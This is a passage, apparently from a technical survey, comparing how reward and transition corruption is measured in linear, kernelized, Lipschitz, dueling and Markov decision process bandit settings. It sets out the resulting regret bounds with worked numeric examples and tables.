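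The lower weights slow learning only to a limited extent. Each observation reduces later uncertainty, so the sum of w·u² over the run is of order d, up to logarithms. In a round with reduced weight, w·u² equals αu, so the uncertainties of all such rounds add up to at most about d/α = √d·C. Multiplying by β gives regret of order dC. The remaining rounds have full weight and add d√T, as they would without corruption.

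For 100 features and a corruption budget of 500, α is 0.02. Suppose the learner observes a direction for the first time, with λ = 1 and an action of length 1. In ordinary ridge regression, a reward that is off by 1 would shift the estimate for that direction by 0.5. With a weight of 0.02, it shifts the estimate by about 0.02. The weights rise with more observations in that direction and reach 1 after about 4,900, if no other observations overlap with it. Until then, u stays high, so the learner keeps returning to the direction.

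He and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm by Wei and colleagues whose corruption term also has no √T factor, but is of order d⁴C∞. That algorithm must also search a region defined by exponentially many constraints, whereas CW-OFUL is computationally efficient. If the corruption budget is unknown, the usual compromise is to assume it is √T. CW-OFUL's regret then stays at order d√T as long as the true budget is at most √T.

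CW-OFUL is deterministic, so against a weak adversary its corruption term is still dC∞. When the set of actions can change, the known lower bound for a weak adversary is only √d·C∞. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* leaves open whether any algorithm can match this bound, because an algorithm can't sample from a fixed design when the actions change.

The learner needs no weighting under a stronger assumption, made by Bogunovic and colleagues, that the features vary randomly enough from round to round to cover every direction. A greedy learner, which always takes the action with the highest estimated reward, then has a corruption term linear in C without knowing C. The limits on unknown budgets do not apply because the learner keeps getting data about every direction, even one that false rewards have made look bad.

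### When the reward weights also change

An algorithm for adversarial linear bandits may not tolerate corruption. In that problem, an opponent may pick new weights in every round, but changing the weights changes all rewards linearly. To lower the reward of (1, 0) by 0.2 without changing that of (0, 1), the opponent has to lower the reward of (0.5, 0.5) by 0.1. An attacker who posts fake reviews can lower the reward of (1, 0) without changing the other two, which no choice of weights can reproduce.

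The problem is easier if the corruption does have this linear form. Zhao and colleagues report that Lee and colleagues assumed linear corruption in a bandit with fixed weights and obtained regret of order d√T + C, under a slightly different definition of regret. The corruption term C is not multiplied by d.

For general corruption and a weak adversary, *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* achieves a regret bound of d√T + √d·C∞, the same rate as with fixed weights. In each round, corruption of size ε_t can bias the estimated total of the best action by up to ε_t·v_t, where v_t is large if the learner rarely samples in that action's direction. The algorithm offsets this bias with a bonus for rarely sampled directions, and its design determines which measure of corruption appears in the bound.

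Earlier algorithms paid a bonus proportional to v_t² in every round. If α is the size of the bonus, the bias that remains and the cost of the bonuses add up to about

Σ ε_t²/α + αdT,

and the best α gives √d·C_sq,∞. The new bonus is paid only when v_t exceeds its previous maximum. The total becomes about (Σ ε_t)²/α + αd, up to logarithms, and the best α gives √d·C∞. If the adversary corrupts 500 rounds of a million by 1 each and d = 100, the new bonus reduces the corruption term from about 224,000 to 5,000.

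As with Exp3, a strong adversary can save its corruption budget for actions the learner rarely plays, because their rewards carry large weights in the estimates. In a linear bandit, corrupting these rewards also shifts the estimates of other actions with similar features.

*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* limits these weights by drawing actions from a more concentrated distribution, which gives regret of order √(d³T) + dC. The corruption term is optimal, but for d = 100 and a million rounds, √(d³T) is a million, which is no better than losing 1 in every round. The algorithm is also unlikely to run in polynomial time. The same paper gives a polynomial-time version with regret of order d³√T + d^(5/2)·C.

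*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, an October 2026 paper by Di and Gu, reduces √(d³T) to d√T. Their algorithm, CRW-FTRL, gives each action i a number r_i, called its radius. When the learner draws action j, it divides the observed reward by r_j before using it to update the estimates, and it adjusts the matrix in the update so that, without corruption, the estimates remain correct on average. The algorithm chooses the radii large enough that corruption of size c shifts the estimate of action i by at most 3c·r_i, whichever action the learner drew, so an adversary can't damage the estimate of a common action more by waiting until the learner draws a rare one.

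The radius of a rarely sampled action can still be large, so corruption can still distort that action's estimate. CRW-FTRL compensates with a bonus proportional to the radius. The radii never decrease, so corruption can shift the estimate for the best action by at most 3C times its final radius over the whole run, and the bonus is large enough to cancel this. The bonuses also make bad actions look better, but this adds only order dC to the regret, up to logarithms, because an increase in an action's radius contributes in proportion to the action's probability, which is low when its radius grows. For arms with no shared features, the radius is roughly 1 divided by the arm's lowest probability so far, and ExpRb bases its additions on the same quantity.

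With K actions, the regret of CRW-FTRL is of order √(dT log K) + dC, up to other logarithmic factors. The learner can handle a continuous set of actions by replacing it with a fine grid. K then grows exponentially with d, but log K is of order d log T, so the regret is of order d√T + dC, again up to logarithmic factors. For 100 features and a million rounds, the grid could have around 10^630 points, so this shows what regret is possible but doesn't provide a usable algorithm. Even with a modest number of actions, each round requires solving an optimization problem for which the paper gives no efficient method with a guarantee.

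According to the paper's AI usage statement, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the core algorithm and main proof strategy and did the detailed derivations. The authors audited the proofs.

### Rewards that are only nearly linear

A linear model can be wrong even if nobody tampers with the feedback, for example when a restaurant's features include its price and cuisine but not its view of the harbour. If every action's true mean reward is within ε of a linear function of its features, the learner sees the same feedback as in an exactly linear bandit where an adversary changes each reward by up to ε. This misspecification is therefore a form of corruption with a budget of εT over T rounds.

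If the misspecification error is at most ε = 0.001 over a million rounds, the corruption budget is 1,000. With d = 100 features, the corruption term is 10,000 (0.01 per round) at the weak-adversary rate and 100,000 (0.1 per round) at the strong-adversary rate. The weak-adversary rate applies because each action's error is fixed before the learner chooses. Its corruption term, √d·εT, is the best possible for misspecification, up to logarithmic factors. Some deterministic algorithms also achieve it, because C_sq is at most εT when the error never exceeds ε.

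In this setting, the "corrupted" rewards are the real ones, since diners do enjoy the view. Regret should therefore use the actual means instead of the linear approximation. The two versions of regret differ by at most 2εT, or 2,000 here, so the choice between them does not affect the order of the bound.

A uniform limit on the error can be too pessimistic. A website may have modelled its best restaurants carefully and the others only roughly. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* studies this case by letting the error of action a be at most ρΔ(a), where Δ(a) is its gap. Bad actions can then have large errors, but the learner encounters those errors only when it takes bad actions. The corruption it receives is at most ρ times its regret R, so an algorithm with a corruption term of dC satisfies, ignoring constants and logarithms,

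R ≤ d√T + dρR.

If dρ is at most 1/2, this gives R ≤ 2d√T, so the misspecification at most doubles the regret. The argument requires the strong measure C, because C∞ would count the error of the worst action in every round, even if the learner had stopped taking that action.

Ignoring constants, for 100 features this reduction tolerates errors of up to roughly 1 percent of each action's gap, while a specialized algorithm in the same paper tolerates errors of order 1/√d, or about 10 percent of the gap. The paper also proves that above this higher level, up to a logarithmic factor, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T.

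## How is corruption measured in kernelized, Lipschitz and preference-based bandits?

A restaurant can put any amount of salt x between 0 and 1 in its soup, and doesn't know which amount maximizes f(x), the share of satisfied diners. The number of options K is infinite, so a corruption term of KC is infinite too. The dimension d can't replace K, because f need not be a weighted sum of known features. The restaurant instead assumes that similar amounts of salt give similar results. This lets it learn about amounts it has never tried, but a false review of one amount also misleads the restaurant about similar amounts.

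### Kernelized bandits

A kernelized bandit expresses this assumption through a kernel k(x, x′), a number up to 1 that describes how closely related the rewards of two actions are. The unknown function f must be smooth in the sense defined by the kernel. From past rewards, the learner computes a predicted reward and an uncertainty u(x) for every action x using a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions.

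The maximum information gain takes the place of the dimension. It is

γ_T = max ½ log det(I + M/λ),

where M contains the kernel values for all pairs of T chosen actions, λ is a noise parameter, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. With λ = 1 and a million rounds, γ_T is 6.9 if all actions have the same reward and about 58 if there are ten unrelated actions. It therefore grows with the number of things the learner has to find out separately. For linear rewards it is of order d, up to logarithms. For the squared exponential kernel, which describes very smooth functions of d coordinates, it is of order (log T)^d.

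*Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett, 2020) measures corruption by adding up, over all rounds, the largest change that the adversary plans anywhere in the domain. This is C∞ with a continuum of arms. The adversary knows f, the past and the distribution from which the learner draws its action, but not the draw. In *A Robust Phased Elimination Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandits* (Bogunovic, Li and colleagues, 2022), the adversary sees the action first, and only the change at that action counts, which gives C. The later paper presents this adversary as the one from 2020, although the 2020 protocol hides the draw. The difference doesn't matter for the 2020 algorithm with a known budget, because that algorithm is deterministic and C∞ therefore equals C.

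The 2020 algorithm widens its confidence intervals. With λ = 1, corruption can shift the prediction for x by at most C·u(x), so the learner adds that amount to its margin of error. The uncertainties of the chosen actions add up to order √(γ_T T) over the run, which gives a corruption term of

C√(γ_T T).

With an information gain of 20, a budget of 500 and a million rounds, this is about 2.2 million, so the bound is useless.

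The 2022 algorithm replaces this term with Cγ_T^(3/2), or about 45,000, by trying few actions and repeating each one often. The learner plans each epoch by repeatedly selecting the action with the highest uncertainty, but it updates the uncertainties only after the planned observations have become noticeably more informative. The plan therefore contains only about γ_T different actions. In an epoch of n rounds, the learner takes each action in the plan at least about n/γ_T times and averages its rewards. The adversary can then shift each average by at most about Cγ_T/n.

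A shift in these averages can move the prediction for another action by somewhat more, up to order Cγ_T^(3/2)/n. As in phased elimination for linear bandits, corruption adds regret in each epoch of about n times the shift in the prediction, or order Cγ_T^(3/2).

For the squared exponential kernel, this upper bound can be far above the known lower bound, although Bogunovic and colleagues call it near-optimal. The corruption term is of order C(log T)^(d/2) in the lower bound and C(log T)^(3d/2) in the upper bound. With d = 2 and a million rounds, C is multiplied by about 14 in the lower bound and 2,600 in the upper bound, ignoring constants.

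In their simulations of 50,000 rounds with corruption budgets of 50 and 100, the standard algorithm GP-UCB had linear regret under several attacks, while both robust algorithms withstood all of them. The 2020 algorithm usually had less regret than the new one, despite its weaker guarantee. Both used much smaller allowances for corruption than the theorems require, because the theoretical values were too conservative.

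### Lipschitz bandits

A Lipschitz bandit assumes only that the mean rewards of two actions differ by no more than the distance between the actions. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (Kang, Hsieh and Lee, 2023) uses C∞ for the corruption budget of a weak adversary and C for that of a strong one. The same budgets cover an adversary that alters the action, because moving an action by 0.01 changes its mean reward by at most 0.01.

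For a known corruption budget C, Kang and colleagues modify the Zooming algorithm, which gives each action it has tried a radius that serves as both a margin of error and a distance. If the learner's estimate for an action x could be off by 0.1, it would learn little from trying other actions within 0.1 of x, so it doesn't try them. As it takes x more often, the radius shrinks, and the learner can test actions that now fall outside it. The robust version adds C/n to the radius after n pulls, as in ordinary bandits. With a budget of 1,000, the radius can't fall below 0.1 until the learner has taken the same action 10,000 times.

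The number of regions the learner has to test depends on the shape of the function near its peak. The zooming dimension is the smallest exponent z for which about r^(−z) regions, each with a width proportional to r, cover all actions whose mean is within r of the best. For the soup, a sharp peak like a roof has z = 0, because the good actions occupy an interval of width about r. A rounded peak has z = 1/2, because the good actions occupy an interval of width about √r, which contains about 1/√r regions.

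A strong adversary can make each of these regions look bad separately, so ruling one out adds regret of about C, as it does with separate arms. Testing r^(−z) regions therefore adds about C·r^(−z). If the learner stops refining at that point, it may lose another r per round, or rT in total. The two amounts are equal when r = (C/T)^(1/(z+1)), which gives a corruption term of

C^(1/(z+1)) · T^(z/(z+1)).

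For z = 1, a corruption budget of 1,000 and a million rounds, r is about 0.03. The learner then has to test about 32 regions and incurs regret of 1,000 in each. Kang and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for a strong adversary when z is a positive integer.

The following table compares this term with their bound for a weak adversary with an unknown budget, ignoring constants and logarithms.

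| Zooming dimension z | Regret without corruption | Extra regret, strong adversary, known budget | Total regret, weak adversary, unknown budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| 1/2 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 63,100 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 31,600 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 31,600 | 100,000 | 178,000 |

The last column is larger because the learner isn't given the budget. It runs layers with different tolerances, as in the layered elimination algorithm for ordinary bandits, and its bound is again multiplicative, C^(1/(z+2)) · T^((z+1)/(z+2)). The lower bound for a weak adversary is only of order C, or 1,000 in every row. Kang and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can get closer to this lower bound. In their simulations, the layered algorithm did best even against a strong adversary, a case its theorem doesn't cover.

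### General function classes

Many learners predict rewards with functions, such as neural networks, that are neither linear nor tied to a kernel or a distance. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) assumes that some function in a known class gives the uncorrupted mean rewards. Corruption is the difference between that function's value and the actual mean reward at the chosen action, so the adversary is strong.

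Ye and colleagues define regret using corrupted rewards. Regret then depends on the corrupted reward of the best action as well as that of the chosen one, so their corruption budget must hold for any sequence of actions. If regret used true rewards, it would be enough to limit the corruption of the actions the learner takes.

The eluder dimension, which replaces d, measures how often a learner that has fitted its past data can still mispredict a new action. An action is independent of earlier ones at scale ε if two functions in the class differ by more than ε on that action, while the sum of their squared differences on the earlier actions is at most ε². The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is independent of those before it, at some common scale of at least ε. It is of order d for linear functions and d² for quadratic functions of d features, up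 to logarithms.

As in the linear case, the learner gives less weight to observations about which it is uncertain. It measures this uncertainty by how much the functions that still fit the past data disagree about the new action, compared with their disagreement on past actions. The regret is of order

√(T · D log N) + D·C,

where D is the eluder dimension and N is the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class closely. For linear functions, log N is of order d, so the bound becomes d√T + dC, the same as for CW-OFUL. With ten features and a budget of 500, the corruption term is 5,000 for linear functions and 50,000 for quadratic ones, ignoring logarithms.

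The linear proof doesn't extend directly to general function classes. A linear function multiplied by a constant is still linear, which makes weights easy to include in the analysis, but a general class may not contain the rescaled function. Ye and colleagues therefore group observations with similar uncertainty, whose weights are nearly equal and roughly cancel. The algorithm is efficient only if the learner can solve the weighted regression efficiently.

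### Flipped comparisons

In a dueling bandit, the learner offers two options, such as two meals, and sees only which one the user prefers. This may be easier for the user to report than a score for each. The adversary can only flip the reported preference, so the budget C counts flips. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) uses this budget when the available options change from round to round. It cites earlier work with a fixed set of arms, in which the regret has one term that is optimal without corruption and another that grows linearly with C. According to *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, uncertainty weighting also extends to dueling bandits.

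The harm from flipping a diner's answer depends on how strongly preferences respond to differences in reward. Suppose two restaurants' rewards differ by Δ, and diners prefer the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), a standard logistic model. For Δ = 0.1 this is 52.5 percent, so an adversary that sees the answers has to flip only 2.5 percent of them to make the restaurants look equally good. A budget of 1,000 flips lasts for about 40,000 comparisons, and a learner that recommends the worse restaurant throughout loses about 4,000 units of reward. In general, a budget of C flips causes a loss of about C/κ, where κ is the slope of the preference probability, here 1/4.

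The factor 1/κ also appears in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, September 2026). In each episode, the learner carries out a sequence of actions, and a person compares the result once with a fixed reference. The adversary sees the person's answer and may flip it, up to C times per run, and the learner knows C. Because the learner gets only one comparison per result, it can't average out the flips by asking again. It gives uncertain comparisons less weight, setting each weight before the answer arrives.

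Ni and Lai evaluate a policy by its average reward in the worst fraction α of outcomes. When the learner knows how its actions affect the state, the regret over T episodes is of order

(d/κ)·√(T/α) + dC/(κα),

up to smaller terms. The corruption term contains 1/α because false answers may concentrate on the worst outcomes, where an error counts up to 1/α times as much as in an ordinary average. With ten features, κ = 1/4, a million episodes and 500 flips, the two terms are 40,000 and 20,000 for α = 1. For α = 0.1, they are about 126,000 and 200,000.

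Comparisons can also make some corruption harmless. Bogunovic and colleagues describe an algorithm by Kirschner and Krause for corruption that can change every round but can't depend on the chosen action. For example, if bad weather lowers every restaurant's rating by the same amount, the difference between any two ratings stays the same. The algorithm uses these differences to keep regret sublinear even if the total corruption grows in proportion to T.

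### Wrong choices: counting rounds or adding up losses

In online inverse linear optimization, a learner learns from an expert's choices. In each round, both face a set of options with known features, and the expert picks the option with the highest weighted sum of features. The learner, which doesn't know the weights, recommends an option and then sees the expert's choice but no rewards. Regret is the difference in value between the expert's choice and the recommended option, according to the expert's weights.

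*Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) defines C as the number of rounds in which the expert doesn't choose the best option. The result applies to M-convex sets of options, which have an exchange property, such as the set of all choices of m items from d. The regret is of order (C + 1)·d log d regardless of the number of rounds, and the learner doesn't need to know C.

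The learner detects corruption when the expert's choices contradict each other. Suppose the expert chooses pasta over soup, soup over salad, and salad over pasta. No fixed set of distinct weights can explain all three choices, so at least one of them was wrong. The learner then discards its conclusions and starts again, which happens at most C times. An adversary can't exploit the learner's ignorance of C as it can in a bandit, because the learner sees the expert's choice regardless of what it recommended.

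Earlier work by Sakaue and colleagues instead sums the value lost through the expert's wrong choices. The two measures can differ greatly, as the following cases with d = 20 show.

| Expert's mistakes | Rounds counted | Total loss | (C + 1)·d log d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 choices, each worse by 0.001 | 10,000 | 10 | 599,000 |
| 10 choices, each worse by 1 | 10 | 10 | 659 |

A learner that copied the expert exactly would lose 10 in both cases. But a tiny mistake can produce the same contradiction as a large one, so the bound based on restarts grows by the same amount for either. The total loss describes the first expert better, but the bound Sakaue and colleagues prove with it grows with log T. Oki and Sakaue leave open whether their own approach can use the total loss without this growth.

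*Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a bound by Dewasurendra of order d plus a multiple of the expert's total loss. The bound doesn't grow with T, but the computation in each round grows like a power of T, with an exponent of order d. The paper's own faster algorithm needs neither budget for some imperfect experts. If regret compares the learner with what the expert actually chose, the algorithm's regret bound is of order d for any sets of options, provided that the expert's choice is at least as good as the learner's recommendation in every round. This condition becomes harder to satisfy as the learner improves, because once the learner recommends the best option, any mistake by the expert violates it. The paper also gives a corruption-robust variant of the algorithm.

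## How is corruption measured in Markov decision processes?

In a Markov decision process (MDP), an adversary can falsify the reward the learner receives or the state it moves to. False rewards have much the same effect as in a bandit. The harm from a false transition depends on how much reward the learner could have collected from the state it should have reached.

Suppose a patient with a chronic illness visits a clinic 20 times, and each visit in good health gives a reward of 1. If someone changes the recorded reward for one visit from 1 to 0, the total recorded reward falls by 1. If someone causes a permanent relapse after the first visit, the total falls by 19. The same relapse after the 19th visit lowers it by only 1.

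A false transition also affects what the learner believes about other actions. The learner estimates how often each action leads to each state and uses these estimates to predict later rewards. If it overestimates the relapse rate of a drug, it predicts lower rewards for that drug and for every earlier treatment that would lead it to prescribe the drug. The relapse also changes what data the learner collects, since a patient who has relapsed provides no information about treatments for healthy patients.

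### Converting transitions into rewards

Let p(s′) be the true probability that an action leads to state s′, and p̃(s′) the corrupted probability. Let V(s′) be the expected total of the rewards that follow from s′. The size of the transition change is the total absolute difference

δ = Σ |p̃(s′) − p(s′)|.

The change shifts the predicted value of the action by Σ (p̃(s′) − p(s′))V(s′). Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting the same constant from every value makes no difference. If the values lie between 0 and H, a convenient constant is H/2:

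Σ (p̃(s′) − p(s′))V(s′) = Σ (p̃(s′) − p(s′))(V(s′) − H/2).

Every term V(s′) − H/2 is at most H/2 in size, so the predicted value shifts by at most δH/2.

With H = 20 and δ = 0.1, corrupting a transition can change the expected value by at most 1, as much as changing one reward from 1 to 0. A δ of 0.1 moves only 5 percentage points of probability, because δ counts the moved probability twice, once at the state that loses it and once at the state that gains it. In the worst case, the probability moves from a state worth 20 to a state worth 0, which lowers the expected value by 0.05 × 20 = 1.

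The limit is lower late in an episode because only H − h steps remain after step h. If the adversary changes the transitions by 0.1 after every visit, the limits for the individual steps add up to 0.05 × (19 + 18 + … + 1) = 9.5. For the chronic patient, this change could be an extra 5 percent risk of permanent relapse after each visit. The expected total for a patient who would otherwise stay healthy then falls from 20 to 12.8. This loss of 7.2 is below 9.5 because a patient can relapse only once.

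### Five ways to measure an attack

In the earlier clinical trial with two visits and two drugs, drug X cures 80 percent of patients and drug Y cures 50 percent. The learner receives a reward of 1 if the patient has recovered by the second visit. Suppose the trial has 10,000 patients, one per episode, and the adversary lowers X's cure rate to 30 percent in 100 episodes. The learner prescribes X in 80 of those 100 episodes and Y in the other 20.

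Lykouris and colleagues count corrupted episodes, so C is 100. The count includes the 20 patients who received Y, because the adversary had changed the MDP before the learner chose a drug.

Chen and colleagues keep separate totals for rewards (C_R) and transitions (C_P). For each step of an episode, they take the largest change over all states and actions, then add these changes over steps and episodes. The attack on X changes two probabilities by 0.5 each, so δ is 1 in every corrupted episode. C_P is therefore 100 and C_R is 0.

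Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, combine both kinds of change by measuring errors in the Bellman backup. This is the one-step calculation that predicts an action's value from its reward and the values of the next states:

(𝒯V)(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a)V(s′).

They scale rewards so that an episode's total is at most 1. If 𝒯_t is the backup in the corrupted MDP of episode t, the corruption of that episode is

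c_t = H · max |(𝒯V)(s, a) − (𝒯_tV)(s, a)|,

where the maximum is over all states, actions and value functions V between 0 and 1. The factor H allows for the same error at every step. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 before scaling, the formula simplifies to

c_t = max (|r̃(s, a) − r(s, a)| + δ(s, a)H/2),

which contains the exchange rate derived above. In the trial H = 2 and δ = 1, so c_t is 1 and the total is 100. Wei and colleagues also use the root-sum-of-squares version, √(T Σ c_t²), which is 1,000 here.

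Ye and colleagues measure the change in the backup only at the state and action the learner reaches. They limit the sum of these changes over episodes, separately for each step. The attack shifts X's backup by 0.5. As in their bandit model, the budget must cover every possible sequence of actions, including one that always prescribes X, so it must be at least 50. The changes over the 80 actual prescriptions of X total only 40.

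Wu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruptions and applications to block MDP*, define C as the number of time steps the adversary alters. The adversary acts after the learner and replaces the reward or the next state. To make X's cure rate look like 30 percent, it has to report about 40 of the 64 recovered patients as still ill, so C is about 40. In the published version, *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruption and Its Application to Block MDP* (2021), C is the number of corrupted episodes. This is also about 40, because the adversary alters one step per episode.

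The table also shows two other attacks on the same 100 episodes. The first lowers X's cure rate only to 79 percent. The second leaves the cure rates unchanged but reduces the reward for each recovered patient from 1 to 0.5.

| Measure | X cures 30% | X cures 79% | Recovery scores 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted episodes (Lykouris and colleagues) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Transition changes, C_P (Chen and colleagues) | 100 | 2 | 0 |
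| Reward changes, C_R (Chen and colleagues) | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Backup error, sum (Wei and colleagues) | 100 | 2 | 50 |
| Backup error, root sum of squares (Wei and colleagues) | 1,000 | 20 | 500 |
| Backup error for any actions (Ye and colleagues) | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Altered steps, on average (Wu and colleagues) | 40 | 0.8 | 74 |

The episode count does not distinguish a slight change in X's cure rate from a drastic one. The number of altered steps does distinguish them for transitions, because a smaller change in a probability requires fewer false outcomes. It does not distinguish small changes in rewards from large ones, since lowering 74 scores by 0.01 each would also count as 74.

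The measures also scale differently with episode length. Suppose the adversary changes every transition by δ = 0.1 in one 20-step episode. That episode adds 1 to the episode count, 2 to C_P, 1 to Wei and colleagues' sum, and 0.05 to Ye and colleagues' total for each step. Two bounds that both contain C may therefore differ by a factor of H or more.

### The regret bounds

The next table omits logarithms and factors that depend on the number of states, actions or steps. T is the number of episodes, and Δ is the gap in value between the best and second-best policies. The gap complexity G is a similar quantity based on the gaps between actions in each state.

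| Source | Adversary | Budget | Regret is counted in | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | weak | unknown | each episode's actual MDP | C·min(√T, G) + C² |
| Chen and colleagues | weak | unknown | uncorrupted MDP | min(√T, 1/Δ) + (1 + C_P)(C_P + C_R) |
| Chen and colleagues | strong | unknown | uncorrupted MDP | √T + (C_P + C_R)² |
| Wu and colleagues | strong | known | true rewards | √T + C |
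| Wei and colleagues | weak | unknown | uncorrupted MDP | min(√T, 1/Δ) + C |
| Ye and colleagues | strong | known | corrupted MDP | √T + C |

G can be much smaller than 1/Δ. Suppose two policies differ only in a state that the learner reaches in 1 percent of episodes, and choosing the wrong action there reduces the reward by 0.1. The gap between the actions is 0.1, but the gap Δ between the policies is only 0.001. A bound based on 1/Δ then allows regret of order 1,000, which is no better than a √T bound over a million episodes.

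Lykouris and colleagues use an unusual benchmark that adapts to each corrupted episode. When X cures only 30 percent of patients, Y is the better drug, so each of the 80 prescriptions of X adds 0.2 to the regret, for a total of 16. In the uncorrupted MDP, X is better, and the 20 prescriptions of Y add 0.3 each, for a total of 6. The two kinds of regret differ by at most CH. Regret of order CH is unavoidable against the adaptive benchmark. If there are two actions at each step, the adversary can give a reward of 1 only to the action the learner is less likely to choose, and the learner then loses at least H/2 on average in every corrupted episode.

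Lykouris and colleagues could not directly apply their layered elimination algorithm for bandits to MDPs, because it samples the remaining actions equally often. In an MDP, the learner may need to choose the right action at each of 20 steps to reach a reward. With two actions per step, random choices succeed about once in a million episodes. They prove that naive elimination can have regret that grows exponentially with H.

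Their algorithm instead uses optimism, choosing the remaining action with the highest plausible value. It still runs layers with different tolerances for corruption, but a cautious layer must be able to correct a fast one in states that only the fast layer's policy visits. The algorithm therefore sometimes switches from a fast layer to a more cautious one in the middle of an episode, so that the cautious layer can take over in those states.

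Chen and colleagues treat each policy as an arm and adapt BARBAR, a bandit algorithm that never drops an arm permanently. With ten states, two actions and five steps, there are 2⁵⁰ policies, about a million billion, so the learner can't try each one. Instead, it runs a few policies, stores the transitions it sees, and combines them into simulated episodes for the other policies. The number of episodes needed grows with the logarithm of the number of policies, but the computation still grows with the number of policies.

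This sharing of data is also why their bound for a weak adversary contains C_P². False transitions can leave the learner with too little data on some states, so it has to restart its current phase. Causing a restart in a phase of 10,000 episodes takes about 100 units of transition corruption, ignoring constants. During each restart, the learner still relies on estimates from the previous phase, which the adversary may also have corrupted, and repeated restarts keep it from correcting them. If the adversary changes only rewards, C_P is 0 and the regret grows linearly with C_R.

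With S states and A actions, the linear corruption terms in this bound are S²A²H²·C_P and SA·C_R. For ten states, two actions and five steps, one unit of transition corruption adds as much to the bound as 500 units of reward corruption. The exchange rate of H/2 would give a ratio of 2.5, and even Chen and colleagues' bound on the error in a policy's estimated value gives a ratio of only H, or 5. Most of the factor of 500 therefore comes from how the algorithm and its proof handle exploration, not from the direct effect of corruption on estimated values.

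Randomly sampling policies no longer protects the learner against a strong adversary. In this setting, Chen and colleagues eliminate policies permanently, using margins wide enough to tolerate corruption of order √(HT). The resulting regret bound has a quadratic term in reward corruption as well as transition corruption.

### A strong adversary with a known budget

Wu and colleagues obtain a linear term against a strong adversary by giving the learner the budget. Their algorithm, CR-MVP, has regret of order

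√(SAT) + S²A + SAC,

up to logarithms, for rewards that add up to at most 1 per episode. With ten states, two actions, a million episodes and a budget of 100, the three terms are about 4,500, 200 and 2,000.

The learner counts how often it has taken each action in each state and where the action led. Altering C steps can change any of these counts by at most C, so after n recorded visits to a state-action pair, with n well above C, the algorithm adds a bonus of 4C/(n − C) to the action's predicted value, on top of an allowance for random error. With C = 100, this bonus falls to 0.1 after 4,100 visits. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bonuses for one pair add up to order C over the run, which gives a total of order SAC for S states and A actions.

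Wu and colleagues also prove that regret of order SAC is unavoidable. In a bandit with K arms, a strong adversary can force regret of order KC by hiding the best arm. The same argument applies to MDPs, where the learner can have about SA separate options, each an action in a state it can choose to visit.

In lecture slides on the paper with almost the same title, Zhang (2021) explains that the adversary falsifies only what the learner observes. The real state stays the same, but the learner chooses its next action based on the false one. For example, if the records wrongly list a recovered patient as ill, the doctor may prescribe treatment the patient doesn't need. Regret counts the reward the learner actually earns from these mistaken actions.

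The same bound applies when the corruption comes from the learner's own mistakes about the state rather than from an adversary. In a block MDP, the learner sees a detailed observation, such as an image, and must infer which of a few hidden states produced it. If it misidentifies a fraction ε of the states, the effect is the same as corrupting about εHT time steps. Learning to identify states this accurately takes on the order of 1/ε steps. Ignoring factors of S, A and H, the regret is therefore about 1/ε from learning and εT from the remaining mistakes. Setting ε to 1/√T makes both terms equal to √T, so the total regret is of order √T. For a million episodes, ε is then 0.001 and each term is about 1,000.

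### Model selection over budgets

Wei and colleagues achieve a linear corruption term without knowing the budget. As in model selection for bandits, they run copies of a known-budget algorithm with different assumed budgets and use the copies' rewards to detect when an assumed budget is too low.

COBE runs several copies of a learning algorithm, each with a different assumed corruption budget. Ignoring factors of S, A and H, the smallest budget is about √T, where T is the number of episodes. For a million episodes, the budgets might be 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and so on. In each episode, COBE picks one copy at random and follows its policy. It picks the first copy about half the time, the second a quarter of the time and the third an eighth of the time.

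Suppose the true corruption is 3,000. The adversary has to act before COBE picks a copy, so the third copy receives only about an eighth of the corruption, or 375 units. It is safe because it allows for 512, an eighth of its assumed budget of 4,096. The first copy also allows for 512, half of its assumed budget, but receives about 1,500, so it may settle on a bad policy.

COBE divides each copy's total reward by the probability of picking that copy, which puts the totals on the same scale. It also allows for chance, corruption and the regret that the copy's own guarantee permits. If a copy still earns clearly less than one with a larger assumed budget, COBE removes the copy with the smallest budget and restarts from the next one. With high probability, it never removes a copy whose assumed budget is large enough.

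The test doesn't have to detect every wrong assumption. If the first copy receives too much corruption but still earns about as much as the third, COBE can keep using it with little harm. If the first copy does badly, the comparison with the third limits how much regret it can add before COBE removes it.

For an MDP with a finite number of states, the resulting regret is of order

√(SAT) + S²A + SAC,

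up to logarithms and powers of H. This has the same form as Wu and colleagues' bound for a known budget, although the corruption measures and adversaries differ. With T = 1,000,000 and C = 1,000, the simplified bound √T + C is 2,000. The earlier bounds with a C² term exceed a million if the corruption is in the transitions, so they guarantee nothing. Wei and Luo's method for environments that change over time has a bound of order √T + C^(1/3)T^(2/3), or about 101,000.

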